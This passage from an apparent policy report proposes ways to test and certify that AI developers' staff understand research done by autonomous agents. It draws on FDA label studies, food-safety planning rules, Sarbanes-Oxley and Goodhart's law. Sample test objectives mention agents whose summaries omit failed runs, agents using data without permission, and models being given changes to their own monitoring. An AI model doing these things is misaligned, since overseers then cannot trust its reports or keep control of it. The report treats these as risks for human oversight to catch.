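Because the targets were missed, the company agreed to put a reminder about condoms on the blister pack, which people see whenever they take a tablet, and a statement on the front of the box that Opill isn't an emergency contraceptive. The study was useful mainly because it showed reviewers which messages had failed and how people had misunderstood them.

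### Trying a model's documentation on research staff

An AI developer could combine the two procedures before giving staff access to a new model. Suppose the model runs experiments on its own and comes with a 20-page guide, a dashboard showing what its agents are doing, and a stop button. Its users fall into three groups: researchers who set its goals, engineers who watch it overnight, and managers who approve large training runs.

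The FDA normally bars a manufacturer's employees from taking part in validation tests, but makes an exception when all the users are employees, as they would be here. The developer should still exclude anyone who wrote the guide or built the dashboard. It could then set objectives like these, which are invented:

| Objective | Test | Target |
|---|---|---|
| Staff know that the stop button halts an agent but not the jobs it has already queued | Scenario: an engineer presses stop at 2 a.m. What is still running ten minutes later, and why? | 90%, at the lower confidence limit |
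| Staff know that an agent's summary may omit failed runs | Scenario: a summary reports a gain from three runs. What would you check before approving the change? | 90%, at the lower confidence limit |
| Researchers can tell which work they must not give the model, such as changes to its own monitoring | Each researcher applies the rule to their current projects, and a reviewer checks the answers | 90%, at the lower confidence limit |
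| Staff can stop an agent that is using data without permission, and trace the models it has affected | Simulated use, with at least 15 people from each group | No set rate; the developer must explain every serious error |
| Staff know where to report minor bugs | One question | None |

The third objective is a self-selection test. A researcher who can recite the rule about monitoring code may not notice that their own project, a faster logging system, would change what the monitors can see.

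People outside the team that wrote the guide should mark the answers. The developer should report new staff's results separately, as drug companies do for people with limited literacy. Staff could consult the guide for most questions, because they would have it at work. The overnight engineers should face the simulated emergency without a reminder to open the guide.

The drug rule is hard to meet with small groups. For the lower confidence limit to reach 90%, at least 96 of 100 people have to answer correctly, or 36 of 36. A sample of fewer than 36 people can't meet the target even with perfect scores. But if the developer has only 20 overnight engineers, it can test all of them and count the correct answers without needing a confidence interval.

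Suppose eight of the 20 engineers thought that the stop button cancelled queued jobs. The developer could put a warning in the guide, but it would be better to make the button cancel them, since these engineers expected it to. Either way, the developer should test the change before release.

Once staff have access, the developer can run its own version of an actual-use study. Unlike Opill's maker, it doesn't have to rely on diaries, because its systems already record whether an engineer opened the failed runs before approving a result. But the records can't show whether the engineer read what they opened.

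Companies that sell AI systems could use the same method to show that their instructions are comprehensible to deployers, as Article 13 of the EU AI Act requires. The vendor in the hiring example, which put its system's main weakness in a statistical appendix, could have given the appendix to recruiters and asked them which applicants needed a manual check.

### Where the comparison with drugs and devices fails

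The FDA's methods depend on being able to list what users must do and know. A pump has a limited number of functions, and Opill's maker could reduce the important messages to 14. An AI agent can attempt almost any research task, so no list of critical tasks will cover all the ways a user could go wrong. The developer can still list the few tasks common to every project, such as stopping an agent, refusing it wider permissions and tracing what it changed. But good results on those tasks wouldn't show that a researcher could spot a subtle flaw in a particular experiment.

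A comprehension study also assumes that the label is accurate. By the time the FDA considered Opill for over-the-counter sale, it had decades of evidence about the drug's effects. A new AI model may be only weeks old when staff start using it, and its developer won't yet know all the ways it fails. Every engineer could understand the guide perfectly and still be unprepared for a failure it doesn't mention. The developer would have to add new failures to the guide as staff found them, then check that people understood the additions.

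AI systems also don't stay in their final form for long. The FDA lets manufacturers limit a new test to whatever a modification affects, which would keep the cost down. But its rules on which changes matter would be a poor fit for AI research. FDA's *Content of Human Factors Information in Medical Device Marketing Submissions, Final Guidance* (2026) sorts products into three categories, and only the third requires the manufacturer to submit a new validation test. For example, if a manufacturer improves the detection algorithm in software that detects gut lesions but leaves the screens, users, training and labelling alone, it needs to submit only a conclusion and a brief summary.

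By that rule, a developer could replace the model behind its dashboard without testing anyone again, provided the dashboard looked the same. But as with an update to the hiring system, staff might keep checking for the old model's failures, so the developer should retest them even if nothing on the screen has changed. If it replaced its main model every four months and 45 people each spent two hours on the test, testing would take 270 staff hours a year. The delay might be harder to accept than the hours spent on testing, because staff can't start using the model until the test is finished.

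## Requiring developers to plan and manage their own oversight

The FDA can tell drug companies in some detail how to test whether people understand a label. A regulator that doesn't know enough about AI research to write such instructions could instead require each developer to write its own. This approach takes its name from *Management-Based Regulation* (Coglianese and Lazer, 2003). The regulator requires a company to analyse the risks of its work and write a plan to control them. It usually also requires the company to follow the plan and keep records, but it lets the company choose its methods.

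A management-based law would require the developer to work out where a misunderstanding could do the most harm, and what to do about it. Other laws would prescribe a step, such as having a person review every code change, or a result, such as having 90% of engineers pass a test.

American meat plants have worked under such a law since the late 1990s. Inspectors used to check meat mainly by sight and smell, which can't detect bacteria. Now each plant has to identify the hazards at every stage of its process and choose "critical control points", where it can remove or reduce them. For each point the plant sets a limit, such as a minimum cooking temperature. It also decides how often to check that the process meets the limit and what to do if it doesn't.

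### When this kind of rule makes sense

Coglianese and Lazer argue that the case for management-based regulation is strongest where results are hard to measure and companies differ too much, or change too fast, for one method to suit them all. Human understanding of AI research fits these conditions fairly well, because showing that failures are rare would take dozens of comprehension audits. Developers also use different tools and replace them within months, and they know better than any regulator which parts of their code matter most.

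The fit isn't perfect, because a regulator can measure some of what staff understand by questioning them. It could require plans from developers and also use outside comprehension audits, much as the US Department of Agriculture requires a plan from each meat plant and also tests the meat for *Salmonella*.

A regulator must also decide whether to approve plans before companies use them. Canada approves fish processors' plans in advance, but the FDA, which has fewer resources, checks plans only when it inspects. Few companies build the most capable AI models, so a regulator could read every plan before it is used.

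### Why a company might plan and then do nothing

Coglianese and Lazer model a company's decision in two steps. Planning costs an amount *C*. Carrying out the plan brings a net gain *M*, which can be negative, and the company learns *M* only by planning. Without a legal penalty, the company plans if its expected gain, E(*M*), is greater than *C*, and carries out the plan if *M* turns out to be positive.

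Suppose a study of how well a developer's staff understand their research would cost $1 million, and the developer expects to gain $400,000 from the findings. It won't do the study unless the expected penalty for skipping it exceeds $600,000. If the law requires the study, the developer may find that its engineers can keep up only if the agents produce less code, at a net cost of $3 million. It will then ignore its own plan unless the expected penalty exceeds $3 million. If inspectors would catch it one time in ten, the fine has to exceed $30 million. California's maximum penalty of $1 million for violating a published safety framework is far too small to deter this developer, unless it also fears for its reputation.

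Sometimes requiring companies to plan is enough to make them act. Massachusetts requires companies that use large quantities of toxic chemicals to look for ways to use less, but not to act on what they find. About 80% of the facilities in one survey still carried out at least some of the projects they identified, presumably because many of the projects saved money. A developer would similarly want to fix a scoring program that its engineers had misunderstood. But it would be reluctant to slow its agents down, so a law on comprehension would have to require developers to carry out their plans too.

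### Results for pollution and food safety

The best evidence that these laws work comes from pollution regulation. In the 1990s, 14 American states adopted planning rules for toxic chemicals. Bennear (2007), in *Are management-based regulations effective?*, used this difference between states to study just over 31,000 American manufacturing plants. Plants subject to the rules reduced their total toxic releases by more than other plants did, and were more likely to cut pollution at its source.

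The comparison with other plants makes this stronger evidence than a before-and-after study. However, states chose whether to adopt the rules, and those that did may have put pressure on polluters in other ways. The data also came from the plants' own reports. *The Impact of Quasi-Regulatory Mechanisms on Polluting Behavior* cautions that monitoring can raise or lower reported releases, depending on whether regulators can verify them.

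The evidence on food is weaker. After meat plants adopted their plans, *Salmonella* in government samples fell by about 10% to 60%, depending on the product. Illness from seven kinds of foodborne bacteria fell by 23% between 1996 and 2001. Coglianese and Lazer point out that these figures don't account for other possible causes. Minor and Parrett's later study of the FDA's fruit juice rule also linked such plans to less foodborne illness.

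Many companies wrote poor plans. When the Department of Agriculture examined 47 meat and poultry plants in depth in 2000 and 2001, it found significant violations at 44 and incomplete hazard analyses at 42. The department already had inspectors at every plant, but they could judge only whether a plant followed its plan, not whether the plan was good. The FDA visited fish processors once a year. About half the time, the production line it had chosen to inspect wasn't running, so the inspector could only read the records.

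In *Management-Based Strategies for Improving Private Sector Environmental Performance*, Coglianese and Nash conclude that such strategies deserve more attention but are unlikely to be reliable enough to become the mainstay of environmental protection. An AI regulator should be at least as cautious, because it has no equivalent of the *Salmonella* samples. It would need to test staff before and after developers adopted their plans to tell whether the plans had improved anyone's understanding.

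### Audits that check only the paperwork

The accounting scholar Michael Power made a well-known objection to this kind of oversight in *The Audit Society* (1997). He argued that as audits spread through British companies and public services, auditors increasingly examined an organisation's control systems instead of its work. Organisations learned to produce the records auditors wanted, so an audit could become a ritual that reassured the public without anyone finding out whether the work was good.

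This could easily happen to a comprehension plan. A developer might have its engineers tick a box to confirm that they had explained each change to a colleague, and an auditor might check that every box was ticked.

But an auditor can pick one of those ticks and ask the engineer to repeat the explanation. The reviewers who found violations at 44 of 47 plants were auditors too, and they checked whether each hazard analysis was complete. Audits like these need people who know the subject well enough to recognise a bad answer. A regulator that can't hire them will probably get the ritual that Power describes.

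Defenders of planning rules could also argue that an imperfect system may still do some good, since *Salmonella* fell even though so many plans were deficient. This reply is weaker because nobody knows how much of the fall was due to the plans.

### The Texas City refinery

On 23 March 2005, workers restarting a unit at BP's Texas City refinery overfilled a tower with flammable liquid. The liquid overflowed and exploded, killing 15 people and injuring 180. A faulty gauge had shown the liquid level falling while it was rising.

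The US Chemical Safety Board's 2007 report found that the refinery's low rate of personal injuries had misled managers about the risk of such an explosion. The rate mostly reflects everyday accidents such as falls. In 2004 it was the lowest in the refinery's history, even though safety equipment was deteriorating.

The refinery was already subject to management-based regulation. Since 1992, the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) has required sites that handle large amounts of hazardous chemicals to analyse what could go wrong, write operating procedures and audit themselves every three years. But the board described a "check the box" mentality at Texas City, where staff signed off on safety requirements that nobody had met. It also found that OSHA had not prioritised planned inspections of the refinery's process safety.

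Safety specialists distinguish lagging indicators, which count past failures such as chemical leaks, from leading indicators, which track whether safeguards are working. One leading indicator is the share of alarms overdue for testing. In 2010 the American Petroleum Institute, an industry body, published a standard that combines both kinds.

The injury rate at Texas City was a lagging indicator, and it also measured the wrong hazard. An AI developer could make the same mistake by relying on its low number of product outages, because a misunderstood scoring program can mislead researchers for months without causing one. It would do better to track leading indicators, such as the number of important systems that nobody left at the company can explain, or the share of overseers who haven't been tested on the current model. The developer could pair these with a lagging indicator, such as the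 number of incidents in which the engineer on duty couldn't say what the agents had been doing. If such incidents become more common even though everyone has passed their tests, the tests probably contain the wrong questions.

### Effective challenge at banks

Banks have long managed the risks of their models, which in banking means quantitative methods for tasks such as estimating whether a borrower will default. US regulators issued guidance on this in 2011 and replaced it in April 2026. The Federal Reserve's new *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management* describes good practices such as documenting models, keeping an inventory of them and validating them, generally before first use.

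It also calls for "effective challenge", meaning critical analysis by people with the expertise to judge a model, enough independence to be objective and enough standing in the bank to get it changed. An AI developer's reviewers could easily lack one of these. A teammate working to the same deadline isn't independent, and a safety researcher who finds a flaw but can't delay the release lacks standing. A senior manager may have independence and standing but be unable to read the code. The guidance doesn't explain how a bank should check that its reviewers understand the model.

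*Model Risk Management* (2026), a bulletin from the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, emphasises that its guidance isn't enforceable. Regulators won't criticise a bank merely for not complying, and they expect the guidance to be most relevant to banks with more than $30 billion in assets. The guidance also excludes generative and agentic AI, which the regulators call "novel and rapidly evolving", so banks must decide for themselves how to control these systems.

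The exclusion means that an AI regulator can't simply copy the banks' rules, though it doesn't show that effective challenge would fail for generative AI. The OCC (2026) has since given bank examiners a framework covering how banks use "Super Intelligence", the US administration's term for AI, with sections on human control and independent challenge. The framework concerns banks' ordinary business, such as lending and fraud detection, rather than the research that produces AI models.

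### What an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate shows

ISO/IEC 42001, the AI management standard, requires policies, risk assessments, assigned responsibilities and internal audits, and independent certifiers can check whether a company meets it. Anthropic's and OpenAI's certificates cover model development as well as products, according to Bodkin and colleagues.

The standard requires staff to be competent, but a company can demonstrate this through employees' education, training or experience. An auditor could therefore accept CVs and course records, which don't show whether engineers understand the code they approve. A certificate is reasonable evidence that a developer has assigned someone to manage AI risks, and an inspector could use it to skip some basic questions about procedures.

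### Leashes instead of guardrails

*Leashes, not guardrails* (Coglianese and Crum, 2025) argues that management-based regulation suits AI in general, because AI has too many uses, which change too quickly, for regulators to set all the limits in advance. It compares fixed limits to guardrails, which protect drivers only where engineers know the course of the road, and management-based regulation to a leash, which gives a dog room to explore but needs a person to hold it. Developers would document a system's goals and uses, identify how it could fail, and open their records to regulators or outside auditors. Requirements would be stricter for more dangerous systems and for those with a history of problems. Fixed rules could still cover well-defined dangers.

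The argument depends heavily on the person overseeing the AI. One of Coglianese and Crum's examples is a self-driving test car that killed a pedestrian in Arizona in 2018. The software detected the woman 5.6 seconds before the crash but couldn't determine what she was, and the human operator was allegedly watching television on a phone. Coglianese and Crum suggest that an outside review of the company's plan might have led to more testing at night.

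A reviewer should also have asked how the company knew that its operators were paying attention. The company would have fully complied with a plan that only required a person behind the wheel. Coglianese and Crum expect almost any plan to include staff training, but they don't propose testing what staff understand. They warn that without continuing supervision, companies may produce plans and analyses as a formality.

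### A sample comprehension plan

A law could require a comprehension plan in a few sentences, but vague wording would be hard to enforce. Massachusetts asks companies for a "good faith and reasonable effort" to find ways to use fewer toxic chemicals, which is open to dispute. The US Environmental Protection Agency's rule on chemical accidents instead lists eight subjects that operating procedures must cover, from normal operation to emergency shutdown. Too much detail would remove the flexibility that makes planning rules attractive, so some regulators keep the binding rule general and publish detailed guidance that companies don't have to follow.

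The guidance could include a sample plan like the one below, which is for an invented developer. The plan could also be a starting point for the internal controls due under the White House Accord. Like a food safety plan, it concentrates on the points where a mistake could do the most damage.

| Control point | Goal | Owner | Records | What an inspector would ask for |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Changing the code that scores models | Someone on the team can explain how it calculates a score and how the score could be wrong | Head of evaluation | A short recorded explanation, made before approval | Three recent changes chosen by the inspector, and an engineer to trace one score through the code |
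| Adding training data | The team knows what its filters removed and what they may have missed | Head of data | A dated note with examples of removed documents | The latest note, and an explanation of why the filter removed a particular document |
| Giving agents wider permissions | Every overseer on duty can stop the agents and trace what they changed | Head of infrastructure | Practical test results, with the model version | The night rota, to compare with the test dates, and an unannounced drill |
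| Losing a key member of staff | At least two people can explain each important system | Each team's manager | A list of those people, updated monthly | An explanation from the second person, without the first in the room |

Each owner is a named person with the authority to pause work until somebody can explain it. The owner also records every time the team misses a goal and what the team does next. Someone outside the research teams reviews the plan every six months and whenever the developer changes its main model. The reviewer needs the same expertise, independence and standing as a bank's challengers.

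The most likely flaw is a missing row, since incomplete hazard analyses were by far the most common violation at the meat plants. The inspector should start with a recent release or incident and trace it back through the research, noting each decision that could have gone wrong. If the plan omits one of those decisions, the inspector should ask whether the developer considered it and why they left it out. For example, this plan doesn't cover engineers who let an agent decide which experiments to abandon.

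An inspector should also be suspicious of records that show no failures. Coglianese and Lazer warn that companies have little reason to record hazards that inspectors are unlikely to find on their own. A regulator could encourage honesty by treating a gap that the developer found and fixed as evidence that the plan works, and by penalising false records heavily. It would also need to protect employees who report false records.

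Publishing the inspector's general questions would help developers prepare. Pape (2026), in *State bank examiners get a playbook for inspecting AI*, reports that the umbrella group for US state bank supervisors has published the questions and documents its examiners may use. An AI regulator could do the same, but it shouldn't announce which code changes it will ask about or when it will hold the drill.

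## Having executives certify that they understand

A comprehension plan gives each control point its own owner, but a regulator may also want one senior person to answer for all of a developer's research. No head of research could check everything that thousands of agents produce. The chief executive of a large company can't check every entry in its accounts either, but US law still requires chief executives to certify them. Congress introduced this requirement in the *Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002*, after accounting scandals at Enron and WorldCom.

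### What the chief executive and finance chief sign

Section 302 requires both officers to certify in every quarterly and annual report that they have reviewed it. They must also certify that, "based on the officer's knowledge", the report contains no untrue statement of a material fact, omits no material fact whose absence would make it misleading, and fairly presents the company's finances. A material fact is roughly one that would matter to an investor.

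The rest of the certificate covers internal controls, the procedures that prevent or catch errors and fraud, such as requiring a second person to approve large payments. The officers certify that they are responsible for these controls, have designed them so that important information reaches them, and have evaluated how well they work. They must also have told the auditors and the board's audit committee about any serious weakness in the controls and any fraud, however small, by people with a significant role in them. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates public companies, doesn't let officers change the certificate's wording, according to its *Certification of Disclosure in Companies' Quarterly and Annual Reports* (2002).

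The phrase about knowledge protects an officer who signs a false report in good faith, but it doesn't apply to the clauses on controls. A chief executive who signs without ever having set up a way to hear bad news has therefore certified something false, even if they knew of no fraud.

Section 906 requires a second, shorter statement that the report fully complies with the reporting rules and fairly presents the company's finances. The criminal penalties, set out in Title 18 of the U.S. Code, apply to this statement. An officer who signs it knowing that the report doesn't meet these requirements faces up to 10 years in prison and a $1 million fine. If the officer does so "willfully", which courts usually take to mean knowing that the act is unlawful, the maximum is 20 years and $5 million.

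Section 304 is easier to enforce against an officer who claims ignorance. If misconduct forces a company to correct its accounts, both officers must repay a year's bonuses and any profits from selling its shares during that year. The text of the section doesn't require the misconduct to be their own.

### How companies prepare to sign

Section 404 requires management to assess the company's financial controls every year. At larger companies, the outside auditor must also give an opinion on them. The auditor tests the controls, for example by picking 25 large payments and checking that a second person approved each one.

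The SEC leaves most of the preparation to the company. It recommends that the company form a disclosure committee, which decides what is important enough to report and answers to the two officers. Many companies also use sub-certification, in which the head of each division signs a similar statement about their own figures, often relying on statements from managers further down. The officers then have some basis for signing and a record of who vouched for what.

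A long chain of signatures can be unreliable even when every manager is honest and careful. If 40 managers each sign a statement that has a 2% chance of containing an important error, and the errors are independent, there is a 55% chance that at least one statement contains such an error.

Certifying a report takes much less work than testing a company's controls. The SEC estimated in 2002 that certifying a foreign company's annual report would add five hours of work, for reading the report and thinking critically about it. The GAO's *Sarbanes-Oxley Act* (2025), a review by Congress's audit agency, quotes a member of one company's audit committee who said that auditors spent 3,000 hours testing controls in 2012 and 8,000 in 2024. The company's audit fees rose from about $900,000 to $3 million.

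That company may be unusual. In the GAO's sample of 98 companies that lost their exemption from the auditor's opinion, audit fees rose by a median of $219,000, or 13%, in the year of the change. Companies also pay for their own staff and software. In a 2023 survey that the GAO cites, these internal costs averaged about $700,000 at companies with one location and $1.6 million at those with ten or more. Thomson Reuters reported that three of the four witnesses at a House hearing in 2025 mainly criticised the cost of the auditor's opinion.

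### Whether certification improved the accounts

Nearly all public companies had to start certifying at the same time, so researchers have no good comparison group. They have learned most from an SEC order from June 2002, a month before the Act, that required the chief executives and finance chiefs of 688 large companies to certify their figures by 14 August. If investors had learned anything new from the signatures, shares in the companies that signed should have risen, and shares in those that missed the deadline should have fallen.

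Bhattacharya, Groznik and Haslem found neither effect in *Is CEO Certification of Earnings Numbers Value-Relevant?* Haslem's explanation was that "the market had already sorted out which were good or bad" (Florida State University, 2007). *CEOs'/CFOs' Swearing by the Numbers* (2006) examined the same order but found that shares in certifying companies did better than expected on average. Studies like these are sensitive to the choice of days and comparison companies, and share prices were moving a lot that summer. They also measure what investors believed, which may not reflect whether the accounts became more accurate.

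*Do CEO/CFO Certifications Provide a Signal of Credible Financial Reporting?* (2014) comes closer to measuring accuracy. It found that companies whose officers certified voluntarily were less likely to use accounting choices to inflate their earnings. But executives with honest accounts have less to fear from signing, so the signature may not have made anyone more honest. A voluntary certificate can also help investors tell companies apart, which a compulsory one can't do if everybody signs.

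The evidence on auditors' opinions is mixed too. The GAO cites a 2023 study of companies that later had to correct their accounts. Auditors had warned about the controls at 34% of them, while the accounts were wrong or in the year before. The other 66% received a favourable opinion, which the auditors revised only after the problem became public. SEC figures for 2014 to 2016 show that 2.5% of small companies exempt from needing an auditor's opinion made a major correction each year, compared with 2.7% of companies in the next size group, which were not exempt. Recently listed companies, which are also exempt, had a rate of 4%, but their youth may explain that better than the exemption.

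### The acquittal of Richard Scrushy

The SEC rarely pursues a false section 302 certificate unless it also finds fraud or a serious accounting irregularity, according to *SOX 302 Certifications* (2020), which reviewed five years of the agency's cases. There seems to be no public count of officers punished for false certificates alone.

The first chief executive charged under the Act was Richard Scrushy, the founder of HealthSouth, a chain of rehabilitation hospitals where a $2.7 billion accounting fraud took place. PBS reported that fifteen former executives pleaded guilty, including all five former finance chiefs, who testified against Scrushy. Prosecutors also played secretly recorded conversations in which Scrushy seemed to make suspicious remarks. The defence argued that subordinates had run the fraud to enrich themselves and then blamed Scrushy to save themselves, according to American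 Medical News (2005). The Seattle Times' *Timeline of case against former HealthSouth CEO Scrushy* (2005) notes that Scrushy never testified.

In June 2005, the jury acquitted Scrushy on all 36 counts. Only one concerned the certificates, and experts told the Los Angeles Times (2005) that a conviction on that count would have been surprising after jurors rejected the fraud charges. Jurors who weren't convinced that Scrushy knew about the fraud could hardly find that he had knowingly certified false accounts. Four years later, an Alabama judge in a civil case, where the standard of proof is lower, held Scrushy responsible for the fraud and ordered him to pay about $2.9 billion.

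Prosecutors would probably find it even harder to prove that a head of AI research had knowingly lied about understanding something. Scrushy's accusers could at least describe conversations about false figures. People who misunderstand their work often don't know it. In Dissanayake and colleagues' experiment, for example, programmers were confident about code with faults they had missed. The law could instead punish recklessness, meaning that the signer ignored an obvious risk of being wrong. *Executive Certification Requirements in the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002* argued for making it a crime for executives to certify accounts recklessly. Under a similar rule, a head of research who signed without asking any questions would risk conviction even if they sincerely believed the certificate.

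### A true report without an informed signer

An executive can certify that a statement is true, that the company has controls to catch errors, or that they understand the work themselves. Sarbanes-Oxley covers the first two. It requires a chief executive to review the report, but not to be able to explain how the company valued its most complicated assets.

A law that copied Sarbanes-Oxley for AI research would have the same limit. Suppose a developer reports that people reviewed 68% of its code changes. The head of research could truthfully certify the figure and the system that produced it without understanding any of the changes. The certificate would make the figure more trustworthy, but a regulator would still not know whether anyone understood the research.

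Recent AI laws and bills mostly require certification from auditors. The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a July bill, would require annual audits of large developers, with the lead auditor certifying the results. The largest developers would also need a licensed verifier, which would certify that its own report was accurate and that it had no conflicts of interest. The Office of Rep. Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) mentions no certificate from a developer's own officers. The bill would, however, prohibit developers from knowingly making inaccurate statements in their reports on new models, except for reasonable statements made in good faith.

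Illinois will require annual outside audits from 2028, but Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* (2026) doesn't list an officer's certificate among the law's requirements. An early version of New York's RAISE Act, published by the New York State Senate, would have required developers to make senior staff responsible for compliance, a weaker requirement than having them sign a certificate. Mascellino's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (2026) reports that the White House accord covers internal controls, audits and board oversight. The standards due in January could add a certificate, though Basu's *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (2026) describes the accord's approach as telling companies to police themselves.

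### A draft certificate for a head of research

A useful clause has to be one that could be false, that somebody could show to be false, and that would lead the signer to do something differently. Here is an invented certificate, to be signed every quarter, with each clause put to that test:

| Clause | Could it be false? | Could anyone show that it was? | What would the signer do differently? |
|---|---|---|---|
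| I have read this quarter's comprehension report | Yes | Sometimes, by asking about its contents | Read it |
| I have questioned the leader of every project on the attached list and, to the best of my knowledge, the report is accurate and not misleading | Yes | Yes for the questioning, by asking the leaders; knowledge is harder to prove | Hold the meetings and query figures that look too good |
| At least two current employees have explained each important system to someone outside its team, without AI, since its last major change | Yes | Yes, from recordings and by asking one of them again | Find the systems nobody can explain before signing |
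| I have told the board and the outside auditor about every important system I know of that fails this test | Yes | Yes, if messages or a colleague show that the signer knew of another | Report problems that could have stayed inside the research group |
| I can explain, without AI, any major decision I approved this quarter | Yes | Yes, if an examiner picks a few and asks | Study decisions more closely, or approve fewer |
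| I understand how our AI systems carry out research | Hardly, because "understand" could mean almost anything | No | Probably nothing |

The last clause should be removed because it is vague, although it comes closest to what a regulator wants to know. The Sarbanes-Oxley standard, "fairly presents", is also vague, but accounting rules and decades of cases have given it a meaning. The clause about major decisions is a better test of the signer's own understanding, as long as the examiner chooses the decisions.

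The clause about questioning project leaders borrows from the form in the New York Rural Water Association's *Certification Statement*. The signer certifies that the information is accurate "based on my inquiry of the person or persons who managed the system". Someone can truthfully say that a report is accurate as far as they know without asking anyone, but they can't truthfully sign this form unless they have asked.

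The clause about important systems depends on who lists them. A head of research could leave off a system that nobody understands, so an auditor should compare the list with the tools behind recent releases. Sub-certificates from team leaders would help only if those leaders had checked the work themselves. A leader who signed after only reading an agent's summary would be certifying the agent's account of the work.

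Even careful signers would sometimes be wrong. The lead of the experiment harness would have signed a false statement about unfinished runs, believing it was true, and the head of research would have relied on it. A certificate therefore can't replace comprehension audits, but having to sign one could give the head of research a reason to request an audit first.

Honest mistakes would be common, so repaying bonuses is a better model for the penalty than prison. A developer could withhold part of the signer's bonus if auditors found that nobody could explain a system on the certified list. It should waive the penalty if the signer had already reported the problem, because otherwise heads of research would have a reason not to look for problems.

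The chief executive should sign too, as under Sarbanes-Oxley. A head of research may know that a team can't explain its code but lack the power to delay a release, and would then be blamed for a deadline someone else set. The chief executive could certify that the head of research had the authority to stop work and that nobody overruled them, or list each time someone did.

Both officers also need a way to sign when they have problems to report. Under section 404, a company with a serious weakness in its controls must report that the controls are ineffective, but it can still file its accounts. A head of research should likewise be able to sign with a list of exceptions, giving each system that nobody can explain and a deadline for explaining it.

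## How comprehension metrics are gamed and distorted

A head of research who could lose a bonus over a comprehension report has a reason to improve staff understanding, but also a reason to make the report look better than it should, which is usually quicker. Economists and psychologists described this problem in official statistics half a century ago.

At a 1975 conference in Sydney, the British economist Charles Goodhart remarked that any "observed statistical regularity will tend to collapse" once someone puts pressure on it "for control purposes". Central banks had begun setting targets for the amount of money in the economy because it had seemed to move predictably with other things they cared about. Those relationships then broke down, seemingly most for the measures the banks had chosen as targets. Goodhart later called the remark a "humorous, throwaway line", in an account that a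 blog reposted as *Goodhart's law* (2018).

The American psychologist Donald Campbell wrote about social programmes at around the same time. According to Campbell's law, the more people use a quantitative indicator to make social decisions, the more it comes under "corruption pressures", and the more it tends to "distort and corrupt the social processes it is intended to monitor". In one of his examples, schools in Texarkana paid contractors according to how much pupils' test scores rose, and the contractors taught the answers to questions on the final test.

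When a metric is made a target, it becomes less informative (Goodhart's law), and the work it measures can also get worse (Campbell's law). If a developer rewards review comments, the number of comments may stop indicating how carefully reviewers read the code, and reviewers may also read less because they are busy writing comments.

### Four ways a measure can fail

*Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) notes that people have stretched both laws to cover many different problems, and it distinguishes four mechanisms.

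The simplest distortion is selection on noise. A test score reflects what someone knows plus some luck, such as whether the questions covered the part of the code they wrote. People with very high scores usually know a lot and were also lucky, so they probably know less than their scores suggest.

The size of this effect depends on the test's reliability, which is the share of the variation in scores that comes from real differences between people. If knowledge and luck both follow bell curves, the best estimate of someone's true level is

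estimated true level = mean + reliability × (score − mean)

If a measure has a reliability of 0.6 and a mean of 70, the estimated true level for a score of 90 is 70 + 0.6 × 20 = 82. If the scores have a standard deviation of 10, the true level could plausibly be anywhere from 72 to 92.

The formula also pulls low scores up, so a score of 50 predicts a true level of 58. Suppose a developer retrains everyone who scored 50 and then tests them with new questions. Their average would rise to about 58 even if the training taught them nothing. To find out whether the training worked, the developer would have to retest some low scorers before training them.

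*Embedded Agency* (2019) calls this mechanism the easiest of the four to overcome, since anyone who knows the reliability of the scores can correct for it. *Some Comments on “Goodhart Taxonomy”*, a blog post, objects that this mechanism doesn't seem to be what the original law was about. The objection seems right, because luck affects scores even when nobody is trying to raise them. But a developer that publishes only its best team's result will still mislead people.

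A relationship may also hold over the usual range but break down at extreme values. Suppose engineers who spend six hours a week reviewing agents' code understand it better than those who spend two. An engineer who spends 30 hours may be doing so because the code baffles them, so a developer who assumes that this engineer understands it best could put the wrong person in charge of the night shift. The developer couldn't have learned this from engineers who spend two to six hours, which is why *Embedded Agency* considers extreme values harder to anticipate than noise.

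A manager can also break the causal link between a measure and the goal. Suppose reviewers who understand a change leave more comments because they see more to ask about. If the manager then requires three comments on every change, reviewers can comply by remarking on variable names, and the number of comments no longer depends on what they understood. In Manheim and Garrabrant's example, a teacher trains pupils in general test-taking skills, and their scores on one test become a worse guide to their scores on another. A course on presenting technical work could similarly raise everyone's marks in an oral examination and make it harder to tell who knows the code.

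The last mechanism is deliberate gaming, which Manheim and Garrabrant consider closest to Campbell's law. A team that knows auditors look for changes with few comments can have an agent add more comments. Rewards can also increase the problem they are supposed to reduce. In a story that may not be true, British officials in colonial India paid for dead cobras, so people bred cobras to collect the money. Similarly, if a developer paid engineers for each gap in their understanding that they found and closed, the engineers might leave some gaps open so they could collect payment for closing them later.

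Only deliberate gaming requires bad faith, so a developer can't prevent distortion just by hiring honest people.

### Cheating by missile officers and auditors

In January 2014, the US Air Force announced that nuclear missile officers at Malmstrom Air Force Base in Montana had cheated on their monthly proficiency exams. Four "librarians" texted answers to colleagues, and one message included a photo of a classified answer, PBS reported. Investigators identified 100 officers as potentially involved and cleared nine, according to WFAE (2014). The remaining 91 were nearly half of the base's launch officers, who numbered about 190 according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Cheating at Malmstrom* (2014). The Air Force punished 79 officers and 10 leaders in some form, according to Lyle's *Air Force leaders announce accountability actions, way forward for ICBM force*.

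*A year later* (Lowther, 2015), written by a member of the investigation team, explains that the missile officers cheated to score 100%, not to pass, because commanders expected perfection and high scores helped with promotion. Many commanders may have known. In a survey of missile officers described in the Associated Press' *Nuke test cheating linked to flawed leadership*, 60.2% of respondents agreed to some extent that squadron leaders were aware of improper behaviour. Yet investigators discovered the cheating only because they searched some officers' phones while looking into illegal drugs.

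The Air Force first changed the exams from a 100-point scale to pass or fail. It later replaced them with an extra monthly session in a simulator, where crews could make mistakes without fear of being disqualified from duty. This removed the reason to cheat, although Lowther called the long-term effects of the reforms uncertain.

Large audit firms have had similar scandals. KPMG's staff shared answers to training exams, some of them in courses that the SEC had ordered after finding faulty audits. KPMG agreed to pay $50 million in 2019 for this and for altering past audit work after obtaining stolen information about upcoming inspections, according to the SEC's *KPMG Paying $50 Million Penalty for Illicit Use of PCAOB Data* (2019). Accountancy Today reports that some staff also lowered the pass mark by changing a number in a web link, and a few passed with less than 25% of their answers correct.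 The exams were direct tests of comprehension, and the SEC described their purpose as testing whether auditors understood certain accounting and auditing principles.

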